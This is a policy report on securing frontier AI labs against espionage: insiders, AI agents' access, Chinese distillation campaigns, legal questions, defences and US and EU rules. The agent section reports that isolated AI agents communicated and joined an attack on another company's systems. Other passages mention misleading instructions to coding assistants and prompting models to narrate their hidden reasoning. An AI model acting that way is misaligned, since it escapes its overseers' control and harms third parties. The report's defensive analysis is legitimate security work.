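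A company considering a ban on foreign nationals should first count how many of the people with access it would exclude. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 200 researchers all know the same four secret methods and 80 of them are foreign nationals. A ban would remove 40 per cent of the researchers, and each of the remaining 120 could still give away all four methods. If the company instead split the group into four teams of 50, with one method each, everyone could keep working, and a single spy of any nationality would get only one method.

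The example makes dividing the work look more effective than it would be, since real research does not divide so neatly and a patient state could recruit in all four teams. A ban would also remove some people who are easier for a foreign government to threaten, but it would not stop citizens who spy for money or out of conviction, or those who are careless. Division is the better first step for most methods. A ban is easier to justify for the few secrets whose leak would do enormous damage.

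Opinions about hiring and trust are strong, but the evidence is limited. *AI Security Priorities* warns that overly restrictive personnel rules can slow research and make it harder for a company to attract talented people, but it doesn't estimate by how much. The experts in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly agreed that the threat was serious and that the strictest measures had significant drawbacks, but they disagreed sharply about whether those measures were worth it. Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research, so the study is more useful for judging which measures would stop a spy than which ones researchers would accept.

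Trust also affects security directly. Colleagues are often the first to notice that somebody is in trouble, and employees who feel under suspicion because of where they were born have less reason to speak up. A company can avoid some of this damage by basing its rules on access and applying the same monitoring to everyone who can open the same files. It can also tell staff what it monitors and who sees the results.

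### AI agents with staff access

AI agents now write code, run experiments and search internal documents using credentials a company gives them. Like an employee, an agent can misuse access it was properly given. METR's August 2026 investigation found that agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated with one another and joined an attack on another company's systems.

An agent can also leak secrets without attacking anything. If a coding assistant can read all of a company's code but the employee using it cannot, its suggestions may reveal another team's methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the assistant then bypasses the access controls on individual users. An outsider who gives the assistant misleading instructions could exploit the same access.

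Many of the rules for human insiders also apply to AI agents. Each agent should have its own account, so that logs show what it did. It should have no more access than its task requires, and never more than the person it is working for. Its credentials should expire when the task ends. It should not be able to change its own permissions or edit its logs. *AI Security Priorities* ranks detailed permissions for agents third among the most important things to develop, though one of its authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents.

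AI agents have no debts or relatives that a foreign state could exploit, but all copies of a model share the same weaknesses. If one copy requests access to the weights, approval by another copy isn't an independent check, so a person should give the second approval. Agents also act much faster than people, so the company needs to limit how much they can read or send before someone checks, and needs a way to halt them all at once.

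These limits become more of a burden as agents do more of the work. A researcher who runs 50 agents overnight does not want to find 50 requests for permission in the morning. Companies can let agents work freely on copies of harmless data and require approval only for actions that touch secrets or reach outside the company.

### Signs that protection works

In 2025, Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls, which its report said targeted non-state attackers. Knowing the intended attackers is more useful to an outsider than knowing the number of controls, which does not show how well any of them work. *AI Security Priorities* notes that written standards alone did not prevent failures in aviation or nuclear power, and that regulators still lack practical ways to check whether AI companies follow their own standards.

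Regulators, investors and large customers can learn a good deal from questions whose answers would be of little use to an attacker:

| Question | Protection probably works | Protection may exist only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| How many people can copy the weights? | A number, lower than last year's | "Only authorised staff" |
| When did outsiders last try to steal something? | A recent date, what they reached and what the company fixed | A certificate, or a test that excluded staff and offices |
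| How long did it take to cut the connection in the last drill? | A measured time | A plan that nobody has rehearsed |
| How many requests for access did you refuse? | Some, with reasons | None, or nobody counts |
| How soon do leavers lose access? | Minutes or hours, checked against the logs | "Promptly" |
| What can your AI agents open? | A list for each type of agent | Whatever the employee using them can open |

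Companies can polish their answers about security, so it helps to ask an ordinary researcher what the controls stop them from doing. If the researcher can't think of anything, the controls probably don't cover the research. Long complaints are also a warning sign, especially if the researcher describes how everyone gets round the rules.

The public mostly has to judge a company's security by its incidents. It is a good sign when the company quickly finds a breach itself and can say what the intruder did and did not reach, and a bad sign when it learns of the breach months later from somebody else. A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence either way.

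## Limiting extraction through paid access to models

Limits on outgoing data can protect a model's weights but not its answers, which the developer sells to the public. A rival can therefore train its own model on those answers, a practice called distillation, without breaking into the developer's systems. Doing so usually violates the developer's terms of use, and the rival often lies about who it is.

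There is good evidence that Chinese AI companies use paid access to extract capabilities from models on a large scale, but little evidence of how much this has helped them. It is also unclear whether the law counts such extraction as trade secret theft. Developers can make extraction slower and less useful, but they probably can't stop it while they sell access to the public.

### How distillation works

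Google researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described distillation in 2015 as a way to train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In their version, the student is trained on the probability the teacher assigns to each possible answer. If the teacher assigns a photo a 70 per cent chance of showing a cat, 25 per cent a lynx and 5 per cent a dog, the student learns that this cat looks more like a lynx than a dog. Customers of a commercial chatbot normally see only the text it produces, so a student trained on that text learns less from each answer and needs more answers.

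A company that wants to distil a rival's model goes through four steps:

1. It writes questions about the skills it wants, such as fixing software.
2. It sends them to the rival's model through many accounts and saves the answers, along with the model's reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It adjusts its own model's weights until the model tends to produce similar answers.

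A developer can also use the teacher model to grade answers. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, DeepSeek used Anthropic's Claude this way and used the grades to train its own model.

Distillation trains a rival's model on a teacher model's answers, which transfers skill at the kinds of task the rival asks about. It does not give the rival the teacher's weights, architecture or training code. The rival still needs chips, engineers and a capable model to start from, and it must collect new answers whenever the teacher improves. It can't distil a model that nobody outside the developer can use. The teacher's safety training may not carry over either. Just Security cites research suggesting that distilled models can keep much of the teacher's ability with weaker restrictions on its use.

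Buying a model's answers is cheap compared with training a model. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges between Claude and three Chinese companies. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens (both invented figures), the 16 billion tokens would cost $240,000. OpenAI spent hundreds of times as much on training GPT-4.

But 16 billion tokens is also a small amount of data. The smaller Qwen2 model in the compression experiments was trained on hundreds of times as much. Distilled answers on this scale could supplement but not replace a company's general training data, although a little well-chosen data late in training can greatly improve a model's performance on particular tasks.

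### The accusations since 2025

The dispute became public after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The model reportedly cost about $6 million to train. According to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, reports soon suggested that OpenAI had evidence this success was not entirely legitimate. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

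In February 2026, three American companies described attempts to extract their models' capabilities. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, so DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, played a fairly small part. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically and had disguised where their requests came from. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, as Lawfare reported.

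The White House followed on 23 April with a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share intelligence with US companies and help them develop defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese labs. In June, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's newest models.

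On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Many of the requests went through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide who the customer is. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

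SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that MiniMax switched its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. MiniMax also tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

China rejected the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called them a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said China's progress reflected its own scientific strength, and told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations". CNN asked DeepSeek and Alibaba for comment, but its story includes no reply from either (carried by Egypt Independent as *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation amounted to theft of intellectual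 property.

Two House committees repeated the charge on 20 November in a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, one group of the report's 12 recommendations concerns imposing costs on illicit extraction.

### Problems with the official account

The public evidence suggests that the Chinese government tolerated the campaigns rather than sponsoring them. The agencies wrote that it was "likely" aware of them but, as SecureWorld points out, offered no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* says leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it.

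The agencies' dates for DeepSeek cannot all be right. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. But at least eight of the twelve came out after R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, both after the stated period had ended.

DeepSeek kept updating both of its models, so it may have used newer American models to train later versions. In that case, the agencies gave the wrong end date, and most of their list is irrelevant to how DeepSeek built the version of R1 that caused alarm in January 2025.

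The list for Moonshot also has odd entries. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had published for anyone to use. It also seems to include one Google image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and under its nickname, Nano Banana. These mistakes suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully, but they don't refute the main accusation, since three American companies separately reported extraction.

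The agencies' most important claim, that distillation was the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development, is also the least certain. They inferred it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can put a lot of effort into something that helps it only a little.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written before the advisory, concluded that the public record did not show how much any particular lab depended on distillation. It noted that the debate had so far relied on what the targeted companies chose to disclose. No independent researcher appears to have published an estimate of that dependence since.

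Official claims nevertheless became stronger during the year. In April, Kratsios wrote that distilled models appeared to match American ones on "select benchmarks" at a lower cost, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. By November, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee had concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" depended on extraction. Their investigation drew on the September advisory, so the public can't treat it as separate confirmation. The committees also received classified briefings, which may have contained better evidence.

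According to the same finding, another source of China's progress is the labelled training data that American firms sell to Chinese labs. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) also reports these sales. The labs don't need false accounts to buy data openly.

Researchers could narrow the uncertainty by training two copies of an open-weight model, one with a few billion tokens of a stronger model's answers and one without, and comparing the results. They would need the stronger model's developer to agree. The experiment would show roughly how much a company could gain from the amounts Anthropic reported, though not what DeepSeek or MiniMax gained. Policymakers need to know this because defences that burden millions of customers are hard to justify if distillation contributes little.

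### Is it trade secret theft?

The main objections to treating extraction through paid access as theft are that the developer sold the model's answers and that reverse engineering is lawful. A customer who breaks terms of use that forbid training a competing model can lose their account or be sued for damages, but breaking a contract is not in itself theft.

Copyright offers little protection against extraction. US copyright law requires a human author, so it is doubtful that anyone owns the text of an AI model's answer. Even where copyright exists, it protects the wording, not the skill another model learns from it.

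The argument that distillation can be theft depends on how a company got the answers and what they reveal together. Opening thousands of accounts under false names involves a lot of misrepresentation, and a collection can be secret even if each item in it is public. In *Compulife v Newman* (2020), a US appeals court ruled that using a bot to gather huge numbers of freely available insurance quotes could amount to misappropriating the secret database behind them. An AI developer could argue that 16 million answers reveal its model in the same way. A court might disagree, because each quote came straight from the database, whereas a model generates its answers.

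Just Security calls the trade secret status of extracted outputs a "novel question" and suggests that the US law against unauthorised computer access may fit better, because the companies used fraudulent credentials. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) thinks neither trade secret law nor the computer access law is likely to be enough against coordinated extraction.

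The strength of a developer's complaint therefore depends on what the customer did:

| What the customer did | Strongest complaint | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bought answers under its own name and trained a rival model on them | Breach of contract | Not theft, and hard to enforce in China |
| Used false identities or resellers to get round a ban | Fraud or unauthorised access | The customer still paid for the answers |
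| Tricked the model into revealing reasoning that the developer hides | Trade secret theft | The developer must show that it took reasonable measures to hide it |

Many people find the AI companies' complaint hypocritical because the companies trained their own models on text and images from the internet, often without permission and sometimes in apparent breach of websites' terms of service. Authors, artists and media organisations are suing them over it. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

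Just Security answers that the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to get past deliberate restrictions, and that copyright owners can sue American companies in American courts. It adds that the US government has its own interest in keeping these abilities away from China's military, whatever American companies did. This answer is good on national security, but less convincing if the complaint is simply that someone trained on material against its owner's wishes, because the same complaint applies to the American companies. A government can avoid the inconsistency by punishing the deception and leaving the training to contract law.

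### Defences and their cost to honest customers

Some honest customers use models in ways that look like distillation. A company may run a million documents through a model, a university may test it on thousands of exam questions, and fifty programmers may share one payment card. Every defence will therefore catch or inconvenience some honest customers. Toner (2026) told the Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

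**Detecting linked accounts.** Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could reach without trying to copy anything. The developer therefore has to notice that the accounts are linked. They may share payment details, send requests on the same narrow topic or reach their usage limits on their first day. Resellers try to avoid detection by mixing in unrelated requests, and they replace banned accounts within hours. One reseller's network included more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

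False alarms would be common when screening accounts for distillation. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of which belong to distillers, and its software flags 90 per cent of the distillers' accounts and 0.5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 21,600 distillers' accounts and almost 50,000 belonging to honest customers, so about seven in ten flagged accounts would be innocent. Closing all of them would be unfair and expensive. The developer would do better to act on groups of accounts, since 500 new accounts with similar payment details and questions are much harder to explain innocently than one heavy user.

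**Identity checks.** A developer could give new customers a small allowance and ask for proof of identity once they exceed it. If the allowance were 100 exchanges, someone would need 160,000 accounts to collect 16 million exchanges without identification. Occasional users would not be affected, but heavier users would lose some privacy and might have to wait for approval. Those who lack accepted documents, or whose government punishes people for using foreign AI, could lose access entirely. Identity checks also fail if a real customer passes and then resells the account.

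Developers can hide a model's step-by-step reasoning or show only a summary, because another model trained on that reasoning learns how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. The agencies said DeepSeek got round such restrictions by prompting models to narrate their reasoning. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Xint found another weakness, a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest customers to see where an answer went wrong, and the answers alone are still useful for training.

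**Altering answers.** The agencies recommend that companies subtly change the answers they send to suspected distillers. A model could reason less deeply, reach the right answer by a different route or vary its style. The agencies advise against telling the customer, who could then switch to another account, but say companies should inform AI safety researchers and outside evaluators.

Secretly giving a suspected customer worse answers is the hardest of these defences to justify. In the example above, almost 50,000 honest customers would unknowingly pay full price for inferior work, and some might rely on it for medical or engineering decisions. The secrecy may not work against professionals, because the agencies' advisory says the Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures. Few ordinary customers have such frameworks. SecureWorld notes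 that any heavy user may now wonder whether their answers are worse than they should be. Varying the style of a correct answer or the steps leading to it does much less harm, so a company should try that first and reserve weaker answers for groups of accounts that it has investigated.

**Sharing alerts.** A reseller banned by one company can move to another, so companies benefit from warning each other. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but Bloomberg reported in April that antitrust worries were limiting what they shared about distillation. A proposal in Just Security would have the US authorities confirm that narrow security alerts are lawful, as they did for cybersecurity information in 2014. One company's mistake could lock a customer out of every major model. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing technical details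 of fraudulent accounts but not customers' questions, deciding independently whether to act on an alert, and giving customers a way to appeal.

Together, these measures could reduce how much a distiller learns per dollar and slow it down, and the delay is useful when models become outdated within months. They won't make extraction too expensive for a large company, since even a tenfold increase would bring the cost of the answers in the earlier example to only $2.4 million.

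### Bills in Congress

The main bill is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. As introduced on 15 April 2026, it would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign entities that carry out "model extraction attacks" or sell fraudulent accounts to those who do. The department would publish a list of attackers. Officials would decide whether to add offenders identified after that first assessment to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. The president could also freeze attackers' assets under general sanctions law.

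The bill's definition of an attack is broad. It covers extraction that gets round access controls or uses false credentials, but breaking terms of use that forbid training another model would also be enough. Officials could infer the purpose from the number, pattern or timing of the questions. Any foreign person who carries out such an attack also counts as an "entity of concern", wherever they live. Read literally, this could include a European university that used its own name and broke a company's terms, but it would not cover an American company that did the same.

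Maldonado supports the bill but wants Congress to narrow it to account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She also wants explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing, and a public summary of the evidence against anyone the government names. These changes are sensible because, without them, a company could change who risks US sanctions by editing its terms of use. Given the errors in the September advisory, named companies should also be able to see and dispute the evidence.

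The direct cost would be small. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates it at $35 million from 2026 to 2031 and expects very few additional people or organisations to face penalties. The cost to American businesses could grow if the government sanctioned a major Chinese developer, because cloud companies would have to screen customers and firms that use Chinese models would face difficult legal questions. Anysphere, for example, built its Composer 2 coding model on a base model from Moonshot.

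Penalties may not change Chinese companies' behaviour. The US government put Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025, but the agencies say that by mid-2026 it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 alone. Zhipu was listed for helping to modernise China's military, so it had no reason to think that ending distillation would get it off the list. A penalty that the government promised to lift if distillation stopped might work better.

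Two other bills address the same problem. Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides announced the AI Cyber Defense Act in October 2026. It would have NIST, the US standards agency, develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers. In the Senate, Senator Schiff's office presents *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) as a response to the campaigns Anthropic and others reported.

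None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026. H.R. 8283 has made the most visible progress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended and approved it 43 to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Hansen was still urging the government to pass it on 15 November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

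H.R. 8283's best chance this year may be the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. On 4 December, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill, but those three concern chips. If H.R. 8283 does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

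## Dividing the work between companies and government

Companies run the systems that hold the secrets, so they can limit who opens their model weights and can close resellers' accounts. Only a government can intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages, investigate a job applicant's contacts with that service or arrest anyone. The two therefore have to share the work, and the hard part is deciding who sets the level of protection and who checks it.

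Under the best division, companies stay in charge of their own defences, the government provides warnings and vetting to every serious developer, and the law imposes a few duties that outsiders can check. The United States has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation, the European Union has a binding duty to protect the most powerful models, and California's law on theft is weak.

### Why companies should run the defences

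The people who built a company's training systems know where copies of its secrets are kept, which alarms are usually false and which restrictions would halt research. They can also change a defence on the day they find a problem. Officials rarely know a company's systems this well. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the US government as a large customer of a technology it did not design and cannot replicate.

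Government access also creates new places for secrets to leak. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. In November 2026, hackers breached an unclassified intelligence system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to Nextgov (2026).

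Suppose a company has a 3 per cent chance of having a model stolen in a year, and it lends a copy to an agency that has an independent 2 per cent chance of having it stolen. The chance that the model is stolen from at least one of them is then 4.9 per cent. The agency's help would have to cut the company's own risk to about 1 per cent to offset the risk from the extra copy. Agencies can avoid most of this added risk by testing models on the company's machines.

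### Why companies cannot do it alone

Companies underinvest in security because they bear only part of the loss from a theft and compete on speed. They also know too little about their attackers. A security team sees what happens on its own network, while an intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has singled out one of the company's engineers. Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies, Defense One reported. He wanted the government to rethink counterintelligence because it no longer holds all the most valuable secrets.

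Companies also grade their own security, and their grades can be very wrong. In 2021 the defence contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 on a Pentagon security scale that runs from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later scored it at −142, and the company took almost a year to correct its figure. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the US government's claims.

### Four arrangements for one company

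The company in the earlier example of three secrets would stop at SL3 for its model weights, although society would gain from SL4. Moving to SL4 would cost the company $400 million and cut the chance of theft by five percentage points, which would reduce its expected losses by only $200 million. The company would therefore be $200 million worse off on average. Suppose it also has revenue of $40 billion a year.

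| Arrangement | When the company moves to SL4 | Who checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary protection with government help | The help is worth over $200 million, or a briefing changes its view of the threat | Nobody, unless the company agrees | The company can decline |
| Condition of contracts or benefits | It would lose over $200 million by walking away | The agency that buys or grants | Secrets outside the deal stay as they were |
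| Legal minimum with inspection | The expected fine is over $200 million | Inspectors | Rules go out of date |
| Government-run project | As soon as the government builds it | The government itself | Delay, and little outside scrutiny |

Under a voluntary arrangement, the government could lend testers, vet staff and help to secure buildings. If this saved the company $250 million, SL4 would cost it $150 million and the company would go ahead. A classified briefing might also work. If it convinced managers that SL4 would cut the risk by 11 percentage points instead of five, the company's own expected saving would rise to $440 million. But briefings only help if a company underestimates the threat, and one that understands it can still leave the public to bear part of the loss.

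A contract condition works if the company wants the government's business enough. If it earns $300 million a year in profit from government work, it will accept SL4 to keep that work, but if it earns only $100 million, it will give the work up. A government can attach the same condition to other benefits, such as federal land for a data centre.

The United States has begun to make security a condition of its defence contracts for AI. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence act, requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for its AI suppliers. They must cover training methods and data as well as weights, with the strictest level close to the protection of national security systems. The Pentagon must also weigh the downsides of slowing AI development. The section applies only to AI that the Pentagon acquires and to what went into making it,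 so a company could sell the Pentagon last year's model and keep its newest, which is the most worth stealing, outside the rules.

Defence contractors show what happens when nobody checks such conditions. From the end of 2017, contractors that handled sensitive but unclassified information had to meet 110 security requirements, but the Pentagon mostly relied on their own assurances that they did. In early 2018, Chinese hackers took 614 gigabytes of submarine warfare data, including plans for an anti-ship missile, from a Navy contractor's unclassified network. The Pentagon announced a certification scheme with outside assessors in 2019, but did not begin writing it into contracts until November 2025. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to build on that scheme where it can. This avoids having to design a new one, but a scheme for AI companies would need to be introduced faster to keep up with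 attackers.

A **legal minimum** also applies to companies that refuse government business, and it removes the disadvantage of being the only one to slow down. But the fine has to be large enough to make compliance cheaper than breaking the rule. The imagined company saves a net $200 million a year by ignoring an SL4 rule, so if inspectors have a one-in-four chance of catching it, that means a fine above $800 million. The maximum for AI developers under EU law, 3 per cent of revenue, would be $1.2 billion for this company, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

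An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress would have set cybersecurity standards for developers of frontier models and created a federal office to review their AI. Writing such standards is difficult because experts still disagree about which measures stop theft by a state. A rule requiring that outsiders regularly try to steal a dummy file would stay useful longer than a list of approved products. Inspectors would learn where the weak points are, so there should be few inspectors, and they should keep their notes on the company's premises.

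A government-run project could aim for SL5, which in the earlier example was worth its cost only if a theft would do more than $100 billion of damage. Moving the work into government would take time, and the company would lose researchers who could not get a clearance or did not want one.

The nuclear programme is the usual precedent. The Manhattan Project strictly compartmentalised its work and guarded its sites, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom British officials had cleared, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was nearly a copy. After the war, US law made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case when another publication printed similar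 material.

Controls on enriched uranium and plutonium have worked better than secrecy about weapon designs, because the materials are hard to make and can be counted. Model weights are somewhat similar, since they are expensive to produce and few people need a copy. Training methods are more like the ideas that Fuchs carried in his head. A government project would therefore protect weights more than methods, and a legal minimum for security, with generous government help, could achieve much of that sooner. For the imagined company, that combination is the best of the four options until a theft of its models could do enough damage to justify SL5.

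### What US policy offers companies

The main offer of help is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. Section 4(c) gives the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI. It lists six kinds of help:

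- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems
- assistance with vetting staff
- security research that companies cannot undertake alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that for defence contractors

This is close to what companies lack. Vetting and joint research in particular would help with the parts of SL5 that no company can manage alone. But the memorandum states only that the partnerships "may include" these things, and it provides no money for them.

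Two months after the deadline, little is publicly known about what companies have received. The NSA joined the FBI and CISA in the September advisory on distillation. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency also has a key role in a voluntary programme for testing models, though its deputy director did not say which companies take part. The agency's centre for this work, now called the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, promises to work with industry and to develop and promote good security practices.

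On 8 December the NSA stated that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the companies' models, research and people, and that it was working with the companies to defend them. The statement, which Lotz (2026) reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, gave no details of the help. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a list of the companies with the least help would be useful to a spy. Publishing the number of companies taking part and the number of staff vetted would give away very little, and would show whether the partnerships exist outside the memorandum.

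Help may also depend on a company's relations with the Pentagon. NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies bars suppliers from being able to switch off or degrade an AI system the military depends on. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. Nguyen sees contracts as the government's way of gaining leverage over technology it does not own. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models, and Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from losing the company's talent and technology.

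The Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that reached the Senate calendar in May, also ties warnings to government work. Its section on sharing threat information covers only companies that serve the military or the intelligence agencies. This is a mistake if the aim is to prevent theft. A foreign intelligence service will also steal from companies without defence contracts, and those thefts would do just as much harm. Agencies can give contracts only to companies they trust and still warn the others.

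Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, came three days before NSPM-11 and is mostly about AI's ability to hack computers. The NSA decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The terms of access must protect confidentiality and intellectual property and address the risk from insiders. The order also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws and rules out using this part of it to set up mandatory licensing.

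Early access could help protect a model if the testers also examined how the company stores it, but the order does not include such a review. The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers might decline to take part and that the order provides no new funding.

Members of Congress have also sought guidance. In June 2025 four members of the House introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which would have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" for preventing theft. The agency would have to identify any level of security that needs substantial government involvement, and describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a secure government facility. Senator Todd Young's version, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), left out the hypothetical project but would require advice on counterintelligence, protecting weights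 and vetting staff.

A shorter version became law in December 2025 as part of the same defence act as section 1513. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that most successful federal AI legislation since late 2022 has passed as part of a defence act. Under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the NSA must publish guidance on defending AI from theft by states, but it can choose whether to consult companies and may classify what it writes. The House bill would have required a final report within 270 days, by 14 September 2026. The act sets no deadline.

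An export rule issued in January 2025 would have required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and set security conditions for foreign data centres that held them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule. The rule could have kept copies out of poorly protected data centres abroad, but it would have done little to protect copies in the United States, and its licence requirement would not have stopped thieves.

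All of this help depends on agencies with problems of their own. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House committee in July that counterintelligence lags partly because the fight against terrorism after 2001 drew resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American companies. Another witness, Seth Jones, said many US states were poorly equipped to track Chinese spying. The government can promise companies the NSA's attention more easily than it can supply enough investigators to follow up every approach to an AI researcher.

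### Binding duties in Europe and California

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure they run on. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

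"Adequate" is vague, but a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in some of the detail. A developer that signs it must decide which attackers its security should stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers it expects. The code does not name foreign intelligence services, but the NSA has announced that these services are targeting AI companies, so a developer would have difficulty arguing that it does not expect them. Signatories must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

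The code's security duties do not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download, so companies do not have to guard models that are no longer worth stealing.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires transparency. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ calculations must publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders as well as outsiders. Developers choose their own measures but must then follow them.

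| | EU AI Act and its code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against theft | Adequate security for the model and its infrastructure | Whatever the developer's published framework promises |
| Reporting a theft of weights | Within five days, for those who signed the code | Within 15 days, but only if it leads to death or injury |
| Who receives reports | The AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
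| Who enforces | The European Commission | The state's attorney general |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

California's reporting rule would miss most espionage. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, investigators could not trace any injury to the theft, so the developer would have no duty to report it. The state could fix this by requiring developers to report any theft of model weights confidentially.

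Neither law requires the government to inspect every company. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers. It still has to find people who can judge whether a company would withstand a state's hackers, and most of them work for intelligence agencies or the companies. EU countries also largely control their own national security and intelligence work, so the Commission's AI Office may know less about the attackers than the developer it is checking does.

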